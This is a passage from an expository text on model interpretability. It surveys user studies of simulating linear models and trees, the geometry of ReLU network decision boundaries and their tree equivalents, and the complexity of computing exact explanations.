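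"What if" questions were harder than simulation here too. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and people answered fewer of them correctly. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, reports a larger gap, with "what if" questions taking about 112 seconds and simulation about 50. The questions were probably harder because participants had to run the model several times to find a change that worked. This matters in areas such as lending, where a refused applicant mainly wants to know what would have changed the decision.

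### Two features or eight

Being able to calculate a model's answer is useful only if it helps people do something else, such as deciding when to rely on the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model:

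price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

A second model had the same three numbers plus weights for six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two models were about equally accurate and, after rounding, gave the same predictions for all the ordinary apartments in the test. In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people saw the two-feature model, the eight-feature model or no model. Some of those with a model could see its weights, while for others the weights were hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. After ten practice apartments, those with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price.

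People with the open two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those with the open eight-feature model did worst, behind even people who could not see any weights. Perhaps they got lost in the arithmetic, while people who could not see the weights went by the practice examples. One of the extra weights was also negative, so that more rooms meant a lower price, an effect of correlated features described in the section on linear models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused people. The researchers had not predicted that the open eight-feature model would do worst, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

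Seeing a simple formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, their final estimates were about as far from the model's predictions with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far the model changed their minds. Participants first estimated every price without a model and later revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The measure was

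weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises an estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weights again did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not matter whether the hidden predictions were said to come from a model or from a human expert.

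Yet people do learn from an open model. In a pilot study, participants shown the open two-feature model made first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had probably memorised the value the model gave to each bathroom and square foot.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, but would have priced it at $816,000 with one bathroom. The model overvalues such apartments because it doesn't use the number of bedrooms.

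People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a hidden model did, even though the formula might have helped them notice the problem. The second experiment confirmed this result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction.

The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who estimate the price before seeing any model are more likely to notice the odd layout, whereas a screen full of numbers can distract from it. In the first two experiments, people had also just guessed the model's prediction, which may have pulled their own estimate towards that guess.

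The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before. With the warning, people corrected it more whether or not they saw the formula, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

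Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as information overload. The warning clearly helped, but two weights and a constant are not much information. People may also have found the price more convincing because they could see how the bathrooms added up to it, and a warning would probably help against that too. Either way, a smaller model would not solve the problem, since this one could hardly be smaller. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead recommend changing the display by flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the weights until someone asks to see them.

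### Rules against weights

Slack and colleagues' results favour trees over weighted sums, but more recent evidence is mixed. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on wines and mushrooms described by six features. Participants used a small decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two to predict a neural network's answers. The tree and the weights were approximations that each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

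For mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 79% of the time, compared with 66% for those who could see the weights. For wines, people working from memory were right 72% of the time with weights and 64% with a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree. They also found that people had trouble remembering trees but did about as well with weights from memory as when they could see them.

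Making the explanations larger had no significant effect. People did about as well with six weights as with three, and with trees of depth three as with depth two. In the apartment experiments, eight visible weights were much harder than two, but the tasks differed. The apartment model predicts a price, so every term matters. A yes-or-no answer depends only on the sign of the total, so people can often get it right by considering just the largest terms.

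Interviews with 24 students showed that they did this. Some ignored small terms and roughly compared the large ones. Others skipped the multiplication and only noted which features were high and which way each one pushed the answer. One student said that deciding became hard when the total was close to zero. An operation count therefore overstates the work people do in easy cases but is more realistic for cases near the decision boundary, where rough estimates fail.

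People asked to change one feature of a wine to reverse the network's answer succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with trees. Some failures occurred because the explanations only approximated the network, so a change that crossed the tree's threshold could leave the network's answer unchanged.

### Equal size, unequal difficulty

Models with the same number of features can differ in how hard they are to read. In generalised additive models, for example, some curves are much more irregular than others. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that such curves required. The number of peaks and dips explained 86.4% of the variation in average ratings across 144 curves. Designers can therefore compare curves by counting peaks and dips, but only for readers who are good with graphs, because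 Kruschel and colleagues excluded anyone who made a mistake on a short graph-reading test. They also removed the axis labels, so the ratings don't show whether people understood what a curve meant.

People may also disagree about which version of a model is easiest to use. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 additive models that predicted demand for rental bikes with similar accuracy, using up to five features. An algorithm used people's ratings to choose a version for each of 53 participants with management experience, and it chose 44 different versions in total. Assigning the 92 versions at random would have produced about 40, so this result is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it may seem. Stronger evidence is that individual participants rated some design choices consistently but differently from one another.

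The tailored versions did not improve people's insights, which scored 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.88 for 55 people who received a random version. Both groups rated the models as very useful, although most of their insights only described the curves. How well people think they understand a model is therefore a poor predictor of what they can do with it.

How well people can follow a model also depends on its features, as Lipton's requirement of decomposability implies. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two data sets. They trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and well understood. For predicting whether someone smokes, the second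 forest used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, and accuracy barely changed.

Sixty people compared explanations of the two forests' decisions. They found the version with familiar features easier to understand in 200 of 300 choices for the smoking data and 185 of 300 for data on telephone customers. When another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the ratings did not differ significantly. These were post hoc explanations, and the study measured preference rather than comprehension. Still, choosing familiar features had almost no drawback here, and an intrinsically explainable model could use them too.

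### Laypeople and experts

The experiments give a rough idea of how large a model people can simulate. Without software, many laypeople make mistakes on models with five features or fewer, and ten features were too many for a practical test. Accuracy is hard to compare across studies because Lage et al. and Bin Rawshan et al. excluded hundreds of people who failed their screening questions, while Slack et al. kept almost everyone.

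Simulation is also only one part of understanding. Someone who makes an arithmetic mistake may still know which features matter and in which direction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, acknowledges that the test measures what people can predict, not everything they understand. In that study, even fully correct explanations did not guarantee that people could predict the answers well.

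Experts can interpret a model using knowledge that laypeople lack. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) describes a short formula that relates the force on a structure to how far the structure moves. An engineer would recognise its two terms as kinds of elastic behaviour. If the same formula related hours of study to exam results, nobody would know what the terms meant, even though it would be just as short and easy to calculate.

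An expert with a computer also doesn't need to simulate a model by hand. They can calculate thousands of predictions in a moment and use the weights to decide which cases to check. Similarly, when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiments, they saw from the $350,000 weight on bathrooms that the model would overvalue extra ones, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this flaw. Participants who were shown the same weight were less likely to correct the resulting error than those who were not.

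## The decision boundary of a deep network

In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did no better than guessing when asked how a small neural network would respond to a changed input. Yet the complete decision boundary of such a network fits on one page. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, outputs zero if the sum is negative and passes it on unchanged if it is positive. The network's boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, each with a formula as simple as a linear classifier's. Larger networks are difficult to explain this way because their boundaries have so many pieces.

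### Three hidden units

Suppose the bank replaces its loan classifier with a network that has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. With amounts in thousands of euros, the hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, income − 2)

h₂ = max(0, payments − 1)

h₃ = max(0, income − payments − 1.5)

and the score is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ − 1. As before, the bank approves anyone with a positive score. The units stand for income above 2,000 euros, payments above 1,000 and money left over above 1,500, although units in trained networks seldom have such clear meanings.

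Each unit switches on at a straight line in the plane of income and payments. The first line makes two regions and the second makes four. The third crosses both earlier lines and splits three of the four regions, which makes seven. The eighth combination, with the second and third units on and the first off, is impossible because someone who pays more than 1,000 and has more than 1,500 left must earn more than 2,500, which switches the first unit on.

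| Units switched on | Score in this region | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | All refused |
| 1 | income − 3 | All refused |
| 2 | −2 × payments + 1 | All refused |
| 3 | income − payments − 2.5 | All refused |
| 1 and 2 | income − 2 × payments − 1 | All refused |
| 1 and 3 | 2 × income − payments − 4.5 | Both |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 × income − 3 × payments − 2.5 | Both |

The last row applies to the applicant who earns 3,000 euros and pays 1,200. The three sums are 1, 0.2 and 0.3. Since all are positive, the units pass them on unchanged, and the score is

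(income − 2) − 2 × (payments − 1) + (income − payments − 1.5) − 1 = 2 × income − 3 × payments − 2.5

For this applicant, the formula gives −0.1, which means a refusal. Setting the formula to zero gives the piece of the boundary in this region, income = 1.25 + 1.5 × payments. The same steps for the row above give income = 2.25 + 0.5 × payments. The two pieces meet at payments of 1,000 euros and an income of 2,750 euros, where the boundary bends, and together they describe all of the network's decisions. Each extra euro of payments raises the required income by 50 cents when payments are below 1,000 euros and by 1.50 euros when they are above it.

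Units in a second layer also switch on along lines, but these lines bend because the units take their inputs from the first layer, whose output formulas change from region to region. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows an example in which three first-layer units make seven regions. The line of a single second-layer unit forms a closed ring through six of them, which brings the total to 13.

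Each region still has one linear formula, however many layers there are. With two hidden layers the score is

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W are tables of weights, the b are constants, and the D contain a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within a region the D don't change, so the expression multiplies out to one weight per input plus a constant. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend this formula, which they take from earlier work, to convolutional networks for images and to networks for graphs.

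### Counting the regions

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each new line can cross all the earlier ones, so the hundredth line adds up to 100 regions. One hundred units therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,051 regions. With m units and d inputs the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace the result to a theorem from 1975 about cutting space with hyperplanes. For 100 units it gives:

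| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 100 or more | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

These are also the typical numbers for a single layer in which every unit receives every input. Randomly chosen hyperplanes are almost never parallel or arranged in other ways that reduce the number of regions, so they reach the maximum. Convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image, have fewer regions than the formula allows.

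Depth raises the maximum much further. Take a function of one input between 0 and 1 that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half and falls back to 0 over the second. Two units are enough for it:

2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − ½)

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same layer gives two peaks with four straight pieces, because the first layer folds the interval in half and the second layer acts on both halves in the same way. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 units could produce at most 21. If the answer is "yes" whenever the output of the ten layers exceeds ½, the decision boundary consists of 1,024 points.

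The same happens with more inputs. According to a lower bound that Xiong and colleagues quote, 100 units arranged in ten layers of ten can divide a plane into at least 2 × 10¹⁴ regions, compared with 5,051 for the same units in one layer.

Such networks need very special weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, took a network that computes a similar sawtooth and added a little random noise to its weights, which removed much of the pattern. They then asked how many regions a typical network has. Their theorem, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), concerns networks with random weights, N units and d inputs, where N is at least d. In any sufficiently large cube of the input space, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

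(T × N)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the units' sums change and how tightly their constants cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick estimate an average of at most N^d / d! regions, about the same as for one hidden layer. A plane divided by 100 units in ten layers would then typically have about 5,000 regions instead of 2 × 10¹⁴.

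Along a straight line through the input space, a unit switches on or off each time its sum passes zero. To switch many times, the sum has to cross zero repeatedly, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights rarely produce either, and training does not seem to produce them. So each unit switches only a few times along the line, whichever layer it is in.

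The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, but experiments suggest that it does. Hanin and Rolnick found that in networks that recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training. They also tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorise random labels. For 96 units and two inputs, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the count never rose above a small multiple of that.

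Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained networks of the same size on random points. They counted 1,151 linear regions at the start of training, 2,455 after long training on 200 points and 4,212 after training on 500. With 10,000 points, which the network could not fit, the count fell to 35.

"Surprisingly few" means few compared with the maximum. The number of inputs, d, is still an exponent in the estimate N^d / d!. For a network with 10,000 units and images of 784 pixels, the estimate is about 10¹²⁰⁵ regions. This is far below the theoretical ceiling of about 10³⁰¹⁰, one region for every combination of units, but still too many for anyone to inspect. The exact count for 10,000 units in one hidden layer is about 10¹¹⁹², so the number is not large just because the estimate is pessimistic.

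Even counting the regions of a given network is hard, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions. Some distinguish regions by which units are on, others by which formula applies. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units, has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. They proved that, under all six definitions, no algorithm can count the regions of every network with one hidden layer in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate is infeasible in general.

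### A network as a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any neural network can be rewritten as a tree with exactly the same outputs. This would remove the difficulty of extending intrinsic explainability to deep networks if it made them as readable as trees.

The rewriting turns every hidden unit into a test of whether the unit's sum is above zero. The tree starts with the units of the first layer. The results determine which of them are on, so the sum of each second-layer unit becomes a known weighted sum of the original inputs, which the tree tests next. After the last unit, the path ends in a leaf that contains the linear formula for the region. The depth of the tree equals the number of hidden units.

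For the loan network this gives three tests and eight leaves, one of which no applicant can reach. Since only the decision matters to the bank, it can merge the five regions in which everyone is refused with their neighbours. Three tests remain:

- Are the payments above 1,000 euros?
- If not, is the income above 2,250 plus half the payments?
- If so, is the income above 1,250 plus one and a half times the payments?

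This is much easier to follow than the network's thirteen parameters. Aytekin gives a similar example, a network with four hidden units trained to compute y = x². Its tree has 16 leaves, but only five are reachable because the tests leading to the others contradict each other. The curve should be symmetrical around zero, but the five formulas show that its outermost pieces begin at −1.16 on one side and 1 on the other.

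The method becomes impractical as networks grow. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and hopes that pruning will remove most of them. Pruning contradictory paths doesn't change the tree's output, but a tree that reproduces the network's score still needs a leaf for every distinct linear formula, so Hanin and Rolnick's counts apply to it too. A tree that reproduces only the decisions may need far fewer leaves, as the loan example shows, but finding which leaves to merge requires examining them. Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training case reaches and treating new cases that would land there as invalid, but the tree is then no longer equivalent to the network.

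The paths are also hard to follow. An ordinary tree with thousands of leaves can still explain one decision in a few short steps, but here a full path has one test for every hidden unit, and each test may combine all the inputs. With 10,000 units and 784 pixels, a single path involves about 7.8 million weights.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses a type of network in which M units implicitly represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 units represent about a billion leaves. The network can be this compact because the tree's branches share parameters. Writing out the tree means repeating the shared parameters on every branch, which makes it far larger than the network it is supposed to explain.

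Villani and McBurney formally prove that the network and the tree are equivalent. They argue that computing the tree lets people understand the network's overall behaviour, but admit that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The equivalence doesn't make a large network readable.

### The same decisions, a different score

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies how well a network with one hidden layer can imitate a decision tree. It distinguishes between matching the tree's decisions and matching its score. A tree that answers yes or no has a score of 1 inside certain boxes and 0 outside, with a sudden jump at the sides. A network computes a continuous score and applies a cut-off, so its decisions can agree with the tree's everywhere even if the two scores are quite different.

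Kumar measures the geometric simplicity of a score by its Radon total variation, which is roughly the smallest total weight size that a one-layer ReLU network of any width needs to produce the score. This measure is infinite for the tree's own score, because steeper slopes need larger weights and a jump is infinitely steep. If the tree tests two or more features, the measure generally stays infinite even when each jump is replaced with a short ramp or an S-shaped curve. Blurring the whole score with a bell curve makes the measure finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

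Matching only the decisions is easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 throughout a box and falls off outside it. A cut-off at exactly 1 recovers the box perfectly. The score's total variation is finite, but as the edges get sharper, the bound can grow as fast as the sharpness raised to the number of features. The cut-off is also at the highest value the score can take, so a network whose output was even slightly too low inside the box would reject cases it should accept.

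In an experiment with a five-dimensional box, Kumar trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden units. A measure of complexity based on their weights rose from 24 to 375 as the networks grew wider. Choosing a better cut-off after training could greatly improve the match with the true box without changing the network. So an auditor who finds that a network and a tree agree on every case knows that their boundaries match, but cannot assume that the tree explains why the network's score rises or falls.

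### Measurements on trained networks

Since nobody can list all the regions of a large network, researchers measure its boundary near particular inputs. Hanin and Rolnick mapped the regions exactly in two-dimensional slices of the input space, for networks with 784 inputs. Their program starts with the whole plane and adds the hidden units one at a time, cutting in two any polygon where the new unit's sum is positive at some corners and negative at others. In higher dimensions, the number of pieces soon makes the method too slow.

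In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) chose directions in which the boundary was close. They worked with networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each of 100 correctly classified photographs, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The search is approximate, so the true boundary may be closer than they found.

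The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In a normally trained network, even the change needed to reach the boundary in the fiftieth direction was too small for a person to notice. Paiton and colleagues also sampled directions between these axes and found that the boundary stayed close in most of them. This is evidence against the idea that misclassified near-copies of an image are rare, isolated points. Still, 50 directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 in these photographs, so little can be inferred from these measurements about the rest of the space.

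Paiton and colleagues also drew cross-sections of the boundary, which preserve distances, unlike the decision maps in the section on support vector machines. In some, the boundary runs smoothly around the photograph, while in others it extends much further away between two close points.

Paiton and colleagues calculated the boundary's curvature at selected points. At each point, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was stronger in the directions they had searched for than in random ones, so a random slice would make the boundary look flatter than it is where it matters most. These results do not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose boundaries are flat within each region and bend only where regions meet. They leave such networks to future work.

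How a network was trained affected its boundary more than its design or accuracy did. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, and so easier to describe with a single linear formula. But adversarial training also made the mix of classes near most photographs more even and less related to what the photographs showed.

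Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measure the size of a network's decision boundary. A grid with 100 points along each axis would need 100⁷⁸⁴ points for a 784-pixel image, so they sample points at random. They then test whether a small change to each point can alter the network's answer. The share of points where it can, divided by the size of the change, is roughly proportional to the boundary's area.

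In convolutional networks trained on three image datasets, smaller decision boundaries were associated with higher accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied with the data and the training method. The networks compared differed mainly in dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the comparison does not establish that a smaller boundary causes better predictions. A single number for the whole boundary can help a developer choose between networks, but it does not explain any particular decision.

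### What one region's formula explains

To explain a single decision, one needs only the formula for the region that contains the input. Finding it takes little more work than running the network once and recording which units are on. The formula is exact within that region, so it avoids the objection that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. In the loan network, the refused applicant would reach the boundary with 50 euros more income or about 33 euros less in payments. Both changes stay within the region, so the formula still holds.

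The formula can also mislead. For the approved applicant, who earns 3,000 euros and pays 500, it is 2 × income − payments − 4.5. The network refuses anyone with this income who pays more than 1,167, but the formula gives a limit of 1,500. The two differ because the formula stops applying at payments of 1,000, where another unit switches on.

To use the formula safely, a person therefore has to know where the region ends. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are inputs, and that the average approaches this limit as the network grows. A typical region in a large network with 784 inputs could have around 1,568 walls, one for each neighbour. Each wall is a linear condition with up to 784 weights and a constant, so describing one region exactly could take about 1.2 million numbers. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, regions that contained data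 tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

The nearest wall is also close to the input. In networks trained on digits, Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance was between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, so a network with 100 times as many units would have its nearest wall about 100 times closer. The input usually has to move further than this before the answer changes, so it may pass through many regions, each with its own formula, before reaching the decision boundary.

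Comparisons with an average case have the same weakness. Villani and McBurney prove that multiplying each weight by the feature's deviation from its average, as for a linear model, gives exact Shapley values for a ReLU network, provided that every mixture of the case's values and the average values lies in the same region. The loan network already breaks this condition. The average applicant earns 2,800 euros and pays 600, which puts them in a different region from the refused applicant:

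| | Formula of the refused applicant's region | True Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of income | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Contribution of payments | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Total difference from the average applicant | −1.4 | −0.6 |

The local formula overstates the effect of payments because it applies the full penalty even to payments below 1,000 euros, where the second unit is off. For images, the condition is much harder to meet because an average image lies far outside the region of any particular photograph.

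Even where the formula applies, it has all the problems of a linear model with hundreds of correlated features. It describes well how the score responds to very small changes in this input, but it rarely explains what a person is likely to want to know, such as why the network classified the photograph as a cat.

### Language models

The idea of a decision boundary fits language models poorly. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

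Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts as an income can, because there is nothing between words such as "loan" and "lawn". Texts also vary in length, so the input has no fixed number of axes. Internally, a model turns each token into a list of numbers, and one can define a boundary in the space of these lists. If each list has 4,000 numbers, the space for a text of 1,000 tokens has four million dimensions, and each extra token adds 4,000. Almost no point in this space corresponds to a text, so the closest point at which the model's answer changes may not correspond to one either.

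A language model also outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, rather than a single class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a boundary could run between any of about five billion pairs. Many systems draw the next token at random according to these probabilities. If one token's probability then falls from 51% to 49% and another's rises from 49% to 51%, the input has crossed the boundary between them, but the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

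The model then adds the chosen token to the input and computes a new set of probabilities, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps. A different token early on can change the meaning of the answer or only its wording. "We can offer you the loan" and "Your application was successful" express the same decision even though their first tokens differ, and two answers that both begin with "Your application" can express opposite decisions. The boundary that matters to an applicant is between answers that mean approval and answers that mean refusal, and no single step of the computation has to contain that boundary.

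Linear regions are of limited help here too. Many language models use units with smooth response curves, and Aytekin notes that even one such unit makes the equivalent tree infinitely wide. These models also multiply computed quantities together, for example when they apply attention weights to earlier tokens. Villani and McBurney show that such products lead to higher-order formulas, so there is no longer one fixed weight per input. Researchers have still found uses for the geometry of regions in this area, such as the work on toxic language that Gaines and Bi mention.

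Narrowing the task can recover an ordinary boundary. A bank could put an applicant's income and payments into a fixed question, ask for "yes" or "no", and compare the probabilities of the two tokens. Varying the two amounts would give a plot like the one for the loan classifier. The plot would show the model's behaviour only for that exact wording, because a rephrased question could produce a different boundary.

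## How hard it is to compute exact explanations

Even if nobody can read a model, a computer may be able to work out exact reasons for its decisions, such as which changes to the input would reverse an answer or which features were enough to determine it. How long this takes depends on the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed that, for a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question exactly is a fundamentally easier computing problem for that class. Mathematicians can settle such comparisons by proof, though the paper doesn't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, which most authors tie to human readers.

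### Four questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues assume that every feature is a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a bank awards points for four such features and approves anyone with at least two points:

| Feature | Points for "yes" | Applicant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 4 | Yes |
| Savings | 3 | Yes |
| Guarantor | 2 | No |
| Late payments | −5 | No |

This applicant has seven points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues study four questions about such a decision:

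- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse it? Here it is two. Any single change leaves at least two points, but with late payments and no stable job the total would be −2.
- How small can a sufficient reason be? Here it also takes two features. A job and savings guarantee at least two points, whatever the other answers are.
- Is a particular set of features a sufficient reason? A stable job alone is not, because someone with a job, late payments and nothing else has −1 points.
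- How many completions of a partial input lead to approval? If the bank knows only that someone has a stable job, there are eight ways to fill in the other three answers, and six of them lead to approval.

With four features, a computer can answer all of these by listing the 16 possible applicants. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ possible applicants, so it needs a faster method, and not every kind of model has one.

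### Classes of difficulty

A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Polynomial-time problems usually remain practical as the input grows, unlike problems that need exponentially many steps. For an input of size 100, the square is 10,000, while the exponential 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" once someone supplies a solution, such as a completed timetable. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time method for one would yield one for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a "no" instead, usually because a single counterexample is enough.

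Two other classes of problems are probably even harder. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question in one step. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

Barceló and colleagues classified the four questions for three kinds of model. The decision diagrams they studied are like trees except that branches can rejoin, so every tree with yes-or-no tests is also a decision diagram.

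| Question | Decision diagrams and trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Exact explanations are never easier to compute for networks than for the other models, which fits networks' reputation for being hard to interpret. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier overall, because the smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute for linear classifiers, while counting is easier for trees.

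### Sorting the weights

For a linear classifier, a computer can find the fewest changes by sorting. It works out how many points each of the applicant's answers gains compared with the opposite answer. Having no late payments is worth 5, the job 4, the savings 3 and the missing guarantor −2. It then reverses the answers one at a time, starting with the most helpful. The total falls from 7 to 2 and then to −2, so two changes are enough. Reversing the k most helpful answers lowers the total at least as much as reversing any other k, so the computer doesn't need to try other combinations.

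The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason. The worst possible applicant has late payments and none of the other features, and scores −5. Holding "no late payments" fixed raises the guaranteed minimum to 0, and holding the job fixed as well raises it to 4, which is enough for approval.

Sorting works because each answer is worth the same number of points regardless of the other answers. But it does not help with counting, because it finds only the highest and lowest totals, while counting requires the number of combinations on each side of the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting problem is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

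Although linear models and networks tie on this question, counting is easier for linear models in two respects. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a tally of how many combinations reach each total and update it one feature at a time. With 1,000 features weighted between −10 and 10, there are at most 10,001 different totals, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Counting is therefore hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits. Even then, a computer can approximate the count as closely as desired in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, networks allow neither fast exact counting when weights are small nor this kind of approximation.

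### The shortest reason in a tree

Three of the four questions are easy for trees. For example, a computer can count completions just by adding up the share of inputs that each leaf covers, which is an eighth for a leaf after three yes-or-no tests. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because it may not lie on the path the case takes through the tree.

Suppose a tree approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has a job, savings and no late payments. It tests for the job, the savings and the late payments in that order, and checks for a guarantor only if the applicant fails one of these tests. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the path gives the reason "job, savings and no late payments". None of these three conditions is superfluous in the sense of the section on trees, because dropping any of them would allow a refusal. But "has a guarantor" is a sufficient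 reason by itself and doesn't appear on the path.

Finding the shortest reason means choosing the fewest features that together rule out every leaf that leads to a refusal. The best combination may not include the feature that rules out the most leaves on its own. Fifty features have about ten billion subsets of size ten. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

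The literature does not always distinguish the smallest sufficient reason from one that merely has no superfluous features. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree as a polynomial-time problem, but it cites a fast method by Izza and colleagues that removes superfluous features without guaranteeing the smallest result.

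### Networks that contain puzzles

Networks are hard because a few ReLU units can encode a difficult puzzle. Suppose a town has four junctions, A to D, and three streets, which connect A to B, B to C and C to D. The town wants to place as few cameras as possible at junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. A network can check any proposed placement. It has one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a camera and 0 if there is not, and one hidden unit per street:

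h₁ = max(0, 1 − A − B), h₂ = max(0, 1 − B − C), h₃ = max(0, 1 − C − D)

Each unit outputs 1 if its street has no camera and 0 otherwise. The network's score is ½ − h₁ − h₂ − h₃, so it answers "yes" only if every street has a camera.

When the town has no cameras, the network outputs "no". The smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse this output equals the smallest number of cameras the town needs. Here that number is two, for example at B and C. A town with 10,000 streets needs a network with 10,000 hidden units, which is easy to write down. But the camera problem, known as vertex cover, is NP-complete, so a fast method for finding the smallest change for every such network would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

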